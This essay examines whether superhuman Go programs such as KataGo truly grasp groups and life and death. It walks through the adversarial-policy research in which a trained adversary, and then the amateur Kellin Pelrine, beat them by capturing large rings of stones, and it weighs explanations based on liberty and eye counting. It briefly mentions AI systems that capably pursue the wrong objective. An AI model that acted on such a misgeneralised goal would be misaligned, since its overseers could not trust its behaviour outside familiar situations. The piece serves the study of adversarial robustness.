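# AI systems that win while missing basic concepts of the task: have they learned a different game?

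## What does it mean to say a winning program learned a different game?

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and later programs became far stronger than professionals. An amateur then beat several of the strongest programs by capturing large rings of their stones.

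Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose students helped to find the weakness. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from early 2023, he said that the programs "have not learned the most basic concept in Go", which is what a group of stones is and whether it is alive or dead. In his view they are only "very good at appearing to be good at Go", thanks partly to billions of practice games. That figure is loose, since KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, had played about 57 million games against itself by the version attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). Russell was struck that different teams had built the programs with different network designs and training data, yet all of the programs made the same mistake in a very simple position.

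Gary Marcus, a scientist and a sceptic about current AI, took a similar view in *David beats Go-liath*. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on a mass of data without much depth, and how it would cope with strange styles of play that its training had not covered.

The obvious reply to both is that a program that beats every professional is good at Go by the only standard the rules supply, which is winning. If Russell is right, the claim has to be about something other than results. He also hedged it immediately, allowing that the programs may have "many fragmentary approximations to the concept". That is weaker than saying they lack the concept, and a program with a rough idea of a group should fail differently from a program with none. Understanding the difference requires a little knowledge of Go and of how the programs learn.

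### The Go that a beginner learns

The full-size board has 19 lines each way. Black moves first, and the players take turns putting one stone on an empty intersection. Stones never move, but they can come off the board. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains capture through liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone along the lines. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, a stone at the edge three and a stone in the corner two. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. They share their liberties, and they leave the board together when the opponent fills the last one. (Go writers often call this unit a string, a chain or a block, and keep "group" for a looser cluster. Here it always means the joined stones.)

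A small capture shows how to count liberties. Let letters run across the board and numbers run up it, and suppose White has a single stone at D4, with four liberties at C4, E4, D3 and D5. Black takes C4, D3 and D5 while White plays elsewhere, which leaves the stone with one liberty. If Black moves next, Black can capture the stone by playing E4. If White moves next, White can play E4 instead, joining the two stones into a group with three liberties at E3, E5 and F4. Black then needs three more moves to capture the pair.

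All four points around the D4 stone are now full, and it is safer only because its neighbour has empty points beside it. Safety depends on the whole group's liberties, and in a long group the ones that matter may be on the far side of the board. To count them correctly, a player has to follow the stones from end to end and count each empty point once.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye of a single point, the attacker can fill all the liberties outside and then play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. A group with two separate eyes is safe for good. A stone played in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the other eye is still open, and the usual rules forbid such a move. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct play, and dead if its owner cannot save it. Dead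 stones can stay on the board until the end of the game, since nobody needs to spend moves capturing them.

The Irish Go Association's *How To Play Go* points out that these two words are not part of the rules, although nobody can play well without them. The rules cover liberties and capture, but whether a group is alive is a judgement about what would happen if both sides played on correctly. This matters for Russell's claim because a program can follow every rule of Go perfectly and still get that judgement wrong.

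The judgement is hardest when two groups without two eyes have each other surrounded. Then comes a race to capture. Say each group has four liberties, none of them shared, and it is Black's turn. The players fill each other's liberties one at a time, and Black takes White's last one while the black group still has one left. If Black spends a single turn elsewhere, White wins the same race by the same margin. A player who thinks the black group has eight liberties will see no hurry, play elsewhere and lose the lot. (When the groups share liberties the sum gets harder, and sometimes neither side can afford to move at all, a standoff called seki.)

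### How the programs learn it

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from game records or from their own play. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learns only from its own play. Its neural network takes in a board position and gives two outputs (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The policy prediction is a probability for each possible move, high for moves that look good. The value prediction is one number that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

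The program does not simply play the move its policy likes best. It searches first. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the policy to a player's intuition and the search to playing out moves in one's head. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and the number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper in which David Wu introduced KataGo, gives the formula that decides where the search goes next. At each step it follows the move with the highest

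V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value found so far behind that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all the moves together.

Suppose that after 100 tries, move A has V = 0.50, P = 0.40 and 60 tries, and move B has V = 0.45, P = 0.05 and 2 tries. A scores about 0.57 and B about 0.63, so the search tries B next, even though B has looked worse so far. In this way the search explores moves it has rarely tried. But V is mostly an average of the network's value predictions, because the search rarely reaches the end of a game. If the network misjudges a kind of position, the search repeats the error until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

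Training is a loop. The network starts with random settings and plays both sides of game after game, which is called self-play. After each game, AlphaZero adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v the value prediction, so the first term penalises bad forecasts of who wins. The second pulls the policy p towards π, the moves favoured by the look-ahead search. The last only keeps the network's settings θ from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then produces better moves to train the network on. Silver and colleagues report that after eight hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

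Groups, liberties and life appear nowhere in that formula. If AlphaZero has such concepts, it has them because they helped it predict moves and results. KataGo gets more direct help. Along with the stones, its network receives a mark on every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. It also trains on predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, which is close to predicting which stones are dead. These aids sped up learning. Without the ownership and score predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. The marks give KataGo some access to the idea of a liberty, but they leave out any count above three, which is most of the counting for a large group in a long race.

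The Elo rating is the standard measure of strength in Go, and it converts a difference in points into an expected share of wins. A player with a lead of d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 400-point lead means about ten wins in eleven games. Russell quotes ratings of around 5200 for KataGo, 3800 for the best human and 2300 for the amateur. Taken at face value, these ratings predict that the best human would win about one game in 3,200 against KataGo, and the amateur one in 18 million.

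Ratings also depend on search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked is rated about 2738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4500 with 512 visits, compared with 3845 for the top human at the time. These estimates assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it fails when an amateur beats KataGo but loses to professionals, so a single rating can't show a specific weakness.

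The programs do lead in ordinary play, though. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that no professional had officially beaten KataGo until July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won that game with a two-stone handicap, which means two black stones were on the board before White's first move. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that Shin went on to win the match two games to one. In the deciding game he had the same handicap and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

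### Four things "the game" can mean

I take it nobody doubts that KataGo plays legal Go.

 

The trouble is that "the game" can refer to at least four things, and a program can match some of them and miss others.

One meaning of "game" is the written rules, but even these vary. When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, whereas programs need a rule that scores the board automatically. KataGo trained on a mixture of rule sets, most often a computer version called Tromp-Taylor, which Wang and colleagues used in their tests. A position that two humans would score as a win for White can be a win for Black under the computer rules.

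Another is the reward, the quantity that training pushes the program to increase. For AlphaZero this is just the result of the game. KataGo's training reward was never exactly "win the game", because Wu wanted a program that would be useful for analysing human games and added a small bonus for a larger margin. In the later setting, with an even score expected on a full-size board, winning by 19 points instead of barely winning adds about 0.2 to the reward, while the difference between winning and losing is 2.

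Self-play also limits the situations that come up in training. It works so well because it supplies an opponent of just the right strength at every stage, but that opponent is a copy of the program. If both sides misjudge a formation in the same way, neither can exploit the other's mistake, so it doesn't lead to losses. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably reach play that no opponent can exploit, so it was reasonable to hope that real programs would come close.

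Wu also deliberately varied KataGo's training games. Board sizes ranged from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, 5% of games gave Black extra moves at the start, and another 5% included an unusual opening move, the best of a few drawn at random. Large rings were still rare. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay by a Go player, Wu guessed that fewer than one game in a thousand naturally produces a cyclic group (one that forms a large closed ring) whose safety is in real doubt.

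Last, there is the rule the network ends up computing, which is its function from positions to moves and values. Training checks this function only on the positions that occur, and only on average. Suppose a network predicts values perfectly except on one position in a thousand, where it is as wrong as it can be. Values run from −1 to +1, so the squared error on those positions is at most 4, and the average over all positions rises by at most 0.004. If learning the correct rule would add more than that to the average through errors on other positions, training favours the incorrect rule.

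The most sensible meaning of "learned a different game" is that the network computes a rule that agrees with good Go in nearly all the situations it trained on but disagrees in some situations outside them. Its win record comes from situations where the two agree, so it cannot show how the network plays elsewhere.

### Three readings of the failure

That still leaves open what sort of rule the network computes. The three main candidates lead to different predictions about positions unlike those in training.

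Russell's main claim is that the program lacks the concept. If so, it has no general grasp of what makes a group safe, only a large stock of patterns that happened to go with safety in its own games. It should then make many different kinds of mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Rings would be one weakness among many, strange shapes without rings would also cause mistakes, and fixing one weakness would do little to fix the others. The program's value prediction should also vary widely with details that don't affect whether the opponent can capture the group.

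The program may instead have an approximate version of the concept, in the form of one fairly general rule for judging groups that goes wrong under some particular condition. Its mistakes should then cluster where that condition holds, and it should handle most other strange positions well. In a minimal pair, two positions that differ only in that feature, the program should get one wrong and the other right. Its value prediction should also be high when it neglects a doomed group, since that is why it neglects the group, and should collapse once the search is deep enough to find the capture.

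The difference between these two readings is one of degree, since enough fragments, joined well enough, amount to an approximate concept. The Go player's essay describes the practical difference. KataGo may almost have the concepts of liberties and live groups, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it may have so many errors that each repair leaves a new exploit to find. The same writer describes learning Go as largely a matter of getting better at recognising these abstractions during play. People also have the concepts in degrees, so it would be odd to insist that a program either has them fully or lacks them.

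The remaining possibility is that the program has a different goal. Gleave and colleagues worry about AI systems that "capably pursue the wrong objective", though they are discussing systems that learn from a flawed automated judge, not Go. In Go, if the side with big connected groups usually won in self-play, a program might come to favour such groups for their own sake. Nobody could tell the difference in familiar positions. In an unfamiliar one, the program would skilfully protect its big group even as it lost the game.

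A program that had learned a different game would judge the board correctly. It would predict the loss and still play the moves that lead to it, whereas a program with a faulty concept predicts a win until its stones are captured. More search should also affect the two differently. It helps a program that has misjudged a group by revealing the capture, but it would only help a program with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

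## How did an amateur beat Go programs stronger than any professional?

The work behind the amateur's wins began when Michael Dennis, who worked with Wang and Gleave, built by hand a position that no real game would produce. Black's stones stand in separate columns, with a large white group to their right. Black moves first and can always win by a simple rule. If White plays between two of the columns, Black joins those two at once. Otherwise, Black joins any pair. Once all the columns are connected, they surround the white group and Black can capture it.

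A beginner could follow that rule, but when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the length of the task, since a single missed reply loses the game.

A position set up by hand proves little about matches, because it might never arise in a game against KataGo. To show a weakness that matters in play, the researchers had to start from an empty board and use only legal moves to reach a position KataGo misjudged, while KataGo played to win. They trained a second program to do this.

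### Training a program to beat one opponent

This second program was an adversary, trained only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. During a game it could place stones or pass, like any player. During training it could also feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, as anyone who runs a copy of KataGo can, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. The victim did not change throughout, so it could not learn from its losses.

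The adversary trained much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own turns, since training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The researchers started it from random settings, hoping it would explore strange strategies rather than become just another strong Go player.

The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own policy because it is playing itself. Those predictions would be wrong against KataGo, so the adversary's search drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy network. Suppose that network gives a 70% chance to a move on the far side of the board and 5% to the only move that saves a threatened group. The search then mostly explores futures in which KataGo leaves the group undefended, so it rates the attack highly.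 A search that assumed good replies would find the saving move and reject the attack.

This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. The researchers also wrote a version that runs KataGo's full search inside the adversary's, but with 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations. So they relied on the first method for the main results.

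A random network loses every game to a strong one and has little to learn from, so the adversary trained against progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers had published networks from all stages of its training. The adversary began against a small, early one that played without search, and moved to the next whenever it won more than half its games. After eleven networks it reached the strongest one then available. The researchers then kept that opponent and raised its search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate before most steps.

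The first training run, on a shorter ladder, produced an adversary that won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so the researchers blocked that trick and started again. In the second run, the adversary eventually found the rings. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reviewed sample games from the whole run and could identify no plan behind the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by leaving KataGo with a huge group short of liberties, amid many single stones that KataGo could capture immediately. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not. The method beat KataGo's strongest network without search but almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

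Rings became the adversary's main strategy at about 270 million training steps. Towards the end of training, it set them up so that the last chance to save the ring came several moves before the capture, and only then did it consistently beat KataGo with search switched on. So KataGo without search had other trouble with large groups too, but the ring was the weakness that search didn't fix.

### How often it won

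The fully trained adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these matches. "Patched" means that KataGo could not pass early.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
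| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on a fast home computer. The 72% figure is the least certain in the table because it comes from only 50 games, which gives a margin of error from about 58% to 83%. Even at 58%, KataGo would have lost more often than it won. KataGo also ran 1,024 searches in parallel to finish those games in a reasonable time, which makes a given number of visits somewhat less effective.

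The games were rarely close. In the sample games in *Cyclic attack*, by the Berkeley non-profit research organisation FAR AI, the adversary played against an opponent using ten million visits. It won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost two games by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives away most of the board to set its trap, so the result depends on whether it makes the capture. It never built a ring on small boards and won no games there.

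Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Its share of the computing was higher than its share of the games because a victim that searches more takes longer over each game. The adversary's own network needed about a fiftieth as much arithmetic per position as KataGo's.

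More search helped KataGo, up to a point. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier adversary, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the final adversary had trained against much deeper search, and its attacks became unstoppable earlier. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in games against lower search. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion, but it still picked a losing move in all five.

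### A ring that any beginner would save

Pelrine comments on a typical win in FAR AI's *Game analysis*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White.

White's opening moves were poor. Before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chances of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which looked dead by any normal standard. Elsewhere White kept near the edges and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helped White later, because Black was so strong in the centre that ignoring White's moves there seemed safe.

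At move 74 White started to use the dead stones. Black's stones around them grew into a closed loop, and for more than a hundred moves White built a second wall around the outside. The black ring now had enemy stones on both sides. A group surrounded like this has to make two eyes, capture some of the stones around it or connect to friendly stones outside. Up to move 189, Black had easy ways to save the ring, any of which would also have kept a huge lead. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found one.

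KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture certain. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not recover and lost by 83.5 points.

KataGo's forecasts help to explain why it left the ring alone. Wang and colleagues tracked them over many games and found that KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The researchers penalized each forecast by −log p, where p is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. A 50% forecast is penalized 0.69 whatever the result, and a 99% forecast of a win is penalized 4.6 if the game is lost. In the games KataGo lost, its average penalty stayed high for most of the game and fell to its normal level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary's forecasts changed more slowly and were less confident.

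Sometimes the collapse came in stages. In another game that FAR AI published, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits. Its estimated chance of winning was 91% on move 248, then below 1% on its next turn. By move 254 it was above 99% again. It fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped for the last time at move 272, one move before Black captured White's ring. These swings happened during a ko, a fight in which each side can keep retaking the same single stone but has to play somewhere else before each recapture. Ko fights are hard to read, and a human's confidence might waver too, but a human would hardly go from certain defeat to certain victory in a single turn and do so more than once.

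The games KataGo won do not show that it recognized the danger either. In all ten that Pelrine examined, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them the adversary could have captured the ring but failed to, partly because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six KataGo broke out or connected to safety, but mostly with moves a player would make anyway to finish off a won game.

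A very early KataGo network did something similar. It was by far the weakest victim, yet the late adversary did badly against it. Pelrine thinks this network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Later networks had learned not to waste moves like that.

### Pelrine does it by hand

Pelrine is a strong amateur. The American Go Association carried a Financial Times report that placed him one level below the top amateur ranking, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his strength to that of an international master in chess. He is still much weaker than the professionals who lose to KataGo.

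He learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then played without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. It was then the strongest program open to challengers on the Go server KGS. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

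He planned to place a small group where the program would surround it, surround the program's stones in turn, and secure the capture before the program defended, all while holding enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36. At move 95 he reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He finished his outer wall by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones in the ring.

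Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start should beat any opponent practically every time. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's outer wall was full of holes when he closed it at move 141, and the program could easily have made its group safe or captured important parts of the wall. It did neither, lost the ring and resigned at move 227.

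Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha.Media. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises players to continue even if they count out the race to capture and it looks unwinnable, because the program will probably play elsewhere.

The adversary was terrible at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. When the researchers put it on the KGS Go server for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. (Kyu ranks count down towards 1 as players improve.) The researchers wanted this result because an adversary that beat KataGo and everyone else might just have been a better Go program, whereas one that loses to novices must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

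In these games against humans, however, the adversary planned its moves as though each person were KataGo without search. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary had trouble even with other versions of KataGo.

### Other programs had the same weakness

To check whether KataGo misjudged rings because of a quirk in its code, the researchers ran the adversary, with no further training, against two other programs that play above human level. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

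Those rates are low, and one reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took them to mean that the attack exposed a problem with only one program. Tony Wang replied that even 3.5% was far more than such a weak player should manage. A player who won that share of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world, but the attacker lost to Wang himself. The attacker also won those games by capturing rings of stones. The reader withdrew the objection after Wang's reply.

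The rates were low mainly because the adversary had learned to beat KataGo in particular. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so it kept mispredicting the moves of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Setting up a ring takes a hundred moves or more, and the opponent can spoil the plan at any point by playing a different move, even if it hasn't detected the threat. David Wu thought such differences in style might play some part, but that the lack of training against the new opponents mattered more.

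Wu had also given Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo test positions with rings in them, and all three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. Consistent with this, Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it had 100,000 visits, and won six games out of nine when it had 4,096. Nine games is a small sample, and the adversary had faced Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, but a person who understood the idea could clearly adapt it to a new opponent in a way the adversary could not. Other people have since used the idea to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program Fine Art.

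### Was it only good preparation?

Chess professionals use computers to search for weaknesses in an opponent's favourite openings, and nobody thinks less of a champion who loses that way. Perhaps Pelrine did the same thing with more computing power. One critic in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined training a program over millions of queries against a simulator of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The program would presumably find a way to beat Carlsen too. If so, the ring shows only that any fixed player has a weakness, and reveals nothing special about how Go programs understand groups.

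JBXKata005 kept losing to the same trick, whereas a human would have become suspicious after the second game at the latest. This happened because KataGo was frozen and could not learn between games, so the repeated losses are not evidence about what the program has learned about Go. The weakness was also hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited it.

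But a prepared opening is usually a particular sequence of moves, and it stops working once the opponent leaves that sequence. Pelrine instead learned an idea that he could explain in a few sentences. It worked against programs whose networks he had never queried, and in games that began with nine enemy stones on the board.

The other difference is who can see the danger. When a computer finds a flaw in a champion's opening, it normally takes another very strong player to understand why the move is bad. KataGo lost its ring in positions where Pelrine thinks much weaker players would have saved it. This is an expert's opinion about beginners, and nobody tested it by showing beginners the positions. The adversary's month on KGS offers some indirect support, since it could hardly have stayed at 17 kyu if its traps had regularly worked on the people it played.

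I think this answers most of the objection. Nobody has run a million-game search against a frozen copy of a human champion, so we can't rule out that people have equally simple blind spots. Even if they do, KataGo still failed to detect that a surrounded group was about to die. That failure is what matters for judging what the program had learned about groups, however much computing it took to find.

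### Were the programs still superhuman?

The same forum discussion turned into an argument about the word "superhuman". The essay's author took the match score as decisive, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, whether they learned them from a computer, a friend or a book. Strong humans could now beat the strongest programs, so in the author's view the programs were probably not superhuman. An earlier title had called Go "unsolved", which annoyed readers because a game is solved only when the result of perfect play is known, and nobody had ever solved Go in that sense.

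The critic with the Carlsen simulator thought it was misleading to say that a human had beaten the programs. Humans had carried out the strategy, but a training process much like KataGo's own had discovered it, at considerable expense. The critic argued that a person who gets enough help from a computer is no longer really the one winning.

Much of that dispute is about who deserves the credit, and settling it wouldn't change what anyone expects to happen on the board. A player who has never heard of the ring attack will lose to KataGo, however strong they are, but one with Pelrine's skill and a few of the adversary's games to study could beat the 2022 version most of the time. The people closest to the work ended up with wording that covers both cases. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, Gleave said the team had started to write "typically superhuman", and Wu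 called the best programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

Handicaps give a rough idea of the gap between a program's average and worst-case play. Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo in 2026, while Pelrine, an amateur, beat an older version after giving it nine stones.

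## What had the programs learned about groups of stones?

KataGo could predict a win with 99% confidence while a ring of its stones was about to die. Wu thinks this happens because KataGo counts liberties in a way that works for nearly every group in ordinary play but fails when a group closes into a large ring. He proposed this in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* and said he was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right.

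### Adding up liberties one step at a time

KataGo's network is convolutional, like many networks that recognise images. It is a stack of layers, each holding a few hundred numbers for every point on the board. Each layer computes the numbers at a point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it, so information travels only one point per layer. *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (Du, 2023) reports that Leela Zero's best network has 40 blocks of two such layers each. Information can cross the board in 18 layers, far fewer than the 80 in that network.

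Wu compares counting a long group's liberties to a game of telephone. Information about the liberties at one end can reach a stone at the other end only through the stones in between. Training also adjusts every layer separately. Wu thinks the easiest method for a network to learn is for each layer to pass running totals along the joined stones in every direction, adding liberties on the way.

A small example shows how this could work. The arithmetic is only an illustration, since nobody has measured KataGo doing it. Assign each liberty to one of the stones beside it. In every round, each stone passes on its own liberties plus whatever total arrived from behind it in the round before. Take four stones in a line, holding 2, 1, 0 and 2 liberties. After three rounds the totals stop changing:

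| Stone | Own liberties | From the left | From the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Every stone ends up with the correct count for the whole group. The method also works for a group with branches, as long as the branches never rejoin.

In a ring of eight stones with 3 liberties among them, the totals keep circulating because there is no end where they can stop. After eight rounds, the total arriving clockwise has collected every liberty once, and so has the total arriving the other way. The count at each stone is therefore 6 plus that stone's own liberties. After sixteen rounds, it is 12 plus the stone's own liberties, although the correct count is still 3.

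Fewer rounds would not fix this. After three rounds, each stone's count leaves out the stone directly opposite, and after four it includes that stone twice. A network also can't use a number of rounds that suits only one size of ring, because a count needs 19 rounds to get from one end of a line of 20 stones to the other.

If the enemy stones around the ring have five liberties, none of them shared with the ring, and the ring has three, the ring loses the race even if its owner moves first. The owner needs to find an escape or a second eye. But if a network counts 12 liberties for the ring, the ring appears to be winning the race and to need neither. Even when the ring is down to two liberties, the network's count after sixteen rounds is still at least 8.

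To count the stones in a ring correctly, the network would need to track which ones it had already counted. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are more likely to cause trouble because they are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in under 0.1% of games, and a notable case appears among top professionals only every few years.

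That estimate comes from experience rather than a count of KataGo's training games, but it has some indirect support. After KataGo's developers set a small fraction of its training games to start from ring positions, its predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months. If rings had already been that common in self-play, the extra games should have made little difference.

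Unlike the original AlphaZero design, KataGo doesn't always pass information one point at a time. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes adding components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer, which helps the network account for who is ahead or for a ko in the opposite corner. But a summary of the whole board would not by itself show which liberties belong to which group, and Leela Zero, which has no such components, also misjudges rings.

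### Breaking the ring

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could tell, without reverse-engineering the network, that it was aware of groups at all, that it had generalised anything about them, or what the wrong generalisation was. Wu answered "Definitely it's not proven!" and then listed the evidence.

Much of the evidence comes from editing positions. Wu drew three cases. In case A, a closed ring surrounds an enemy group, and KataGo misjudges the position. In cases B and C, the enemy group still has no way out, but the stones around it don't form a closed ring, and KataGo judges both positions correctly. Stones that touch only at a corner are not joined, so a diagonal break can open the ring while still separating the enemy stones inside it from those outside. The results were the same whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between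 the two groups.

KataGo's ownership predictions also showed Wu which groups the network rated as likely to survive. In a reply to RobertJasiek, Wu described changing many positions by making or breaking connections, filling eyes, and adding or removing liberties. Of these changes, only a new connection that closed the ring produced the big error.

Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In a position from a real game against KataGo, they changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The score changed by at most one point, every group kept the same liberties and status, and the best next moves stayed the same. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened in a position the researchers built by hand, where the edit didn't change the score at all.

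An approximate concept with one specific fault should produce this kind of minimal pair. A program that relied on unrelated patterns might also react to a changed stone, but we would have no particular reason to expect its mistakes to follow the ring from position to position. We can't tell from this evidence how often closing a ring causes the error, because Wu gives no tally of the positions, and Wang and colleagues describe only three pairs in which the edit broke or completed a ring.

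Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021, when people first noticed the weakness. Leela Zero shares the weakness even though its network receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so KataGo's extra liberty inputs can't be the cause. But all four programs combine a convolutional network with training by self-play, so the tests don't show which of the two is responsible. Wu did not know whether a transformer, the design behind language models, would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) and other work later took up that question.

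Wu's experiments from years earlier bear more directly on the idea of passing information along a group. Wu trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. When a large group had one or two eyes, Wu found that they affected the ownership predictions only up to a certain distance along the group. Beyond that, the network no longer predicted that stones in the same group were definitely alive. So information about an eye does spread through a group step by step, but these networks don't show what happens when it travels all the way round a ring and returns to where it started.

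### Liberties or eyes?

The simplest version of Wu's hypothesis, that the network overcounts the ring's liberties, is a poor explanation for KataGo's confidence. KataGo's input already marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count them. Yet its forecast often stayed high until one move before the capture, when the ring had been down to a few liberties for some time.

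Eyes may be a better explanation than liberties. Commenting on Du's study, Wu recommended studying eyes first, since external experiments suggested that networks misjudge eyes around rings in the same way. A group with two eyes is safe, so a network that counts two will predict survival with near certainty. Having many liberties is weaker evidence of survival, because a surrounded group with no eyes will still die if all the groups around it are permanently safe.

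The network may count a ring's one real eye as two because information about it arrives from both directions around the ring. A group with two one-point eyes can have just two liberties and still be impossible to capture, so the mark for two liberties would not contradict this mistake, but the mark for one liberty would. That would fit a forecast that collapses only at the last moment, but this explanation is a guess, and testing it would require looking inside the network.

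Wu also doubts that any strong network tracks the textbook number of liberties. Expert players care more about how many moves a capture would take. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them inside an eye, and the opponent has to make a connecting move before it can safely fill the other. Capturing the group takes three moves, so Wu would say that it has three "fighting liberties". This number can change with the purpose of the fight, and it may not be a whole number when there is a ko. Because the target is so vague, Wu is less surprised that networks end up with "a pile of hacks and heuristics".

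People have also found positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari (has one liberty left). Wang and colleagues mention similar failures with very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human would judge correctly. An exact running total should work as well for a large group as for a small one, provided the group has no loop and the network has enough layers. These cases suggest that the programs learned a cruder rule, which becomes less reliable as groups grow and fails worst on rings.

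A language-based Go model, which is a very different kind of program, shows a similar pattern. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions in which a marked move gave atari on one board but not on the other. The model answered both correctly for 14.6% of the pairs and called both moves atari for 58.1%. It also did worse on larger groups. The model responds to signs of few liberties but doesn't reliably detect when exactly one is left, though these results are little evidence about how it handles rings.

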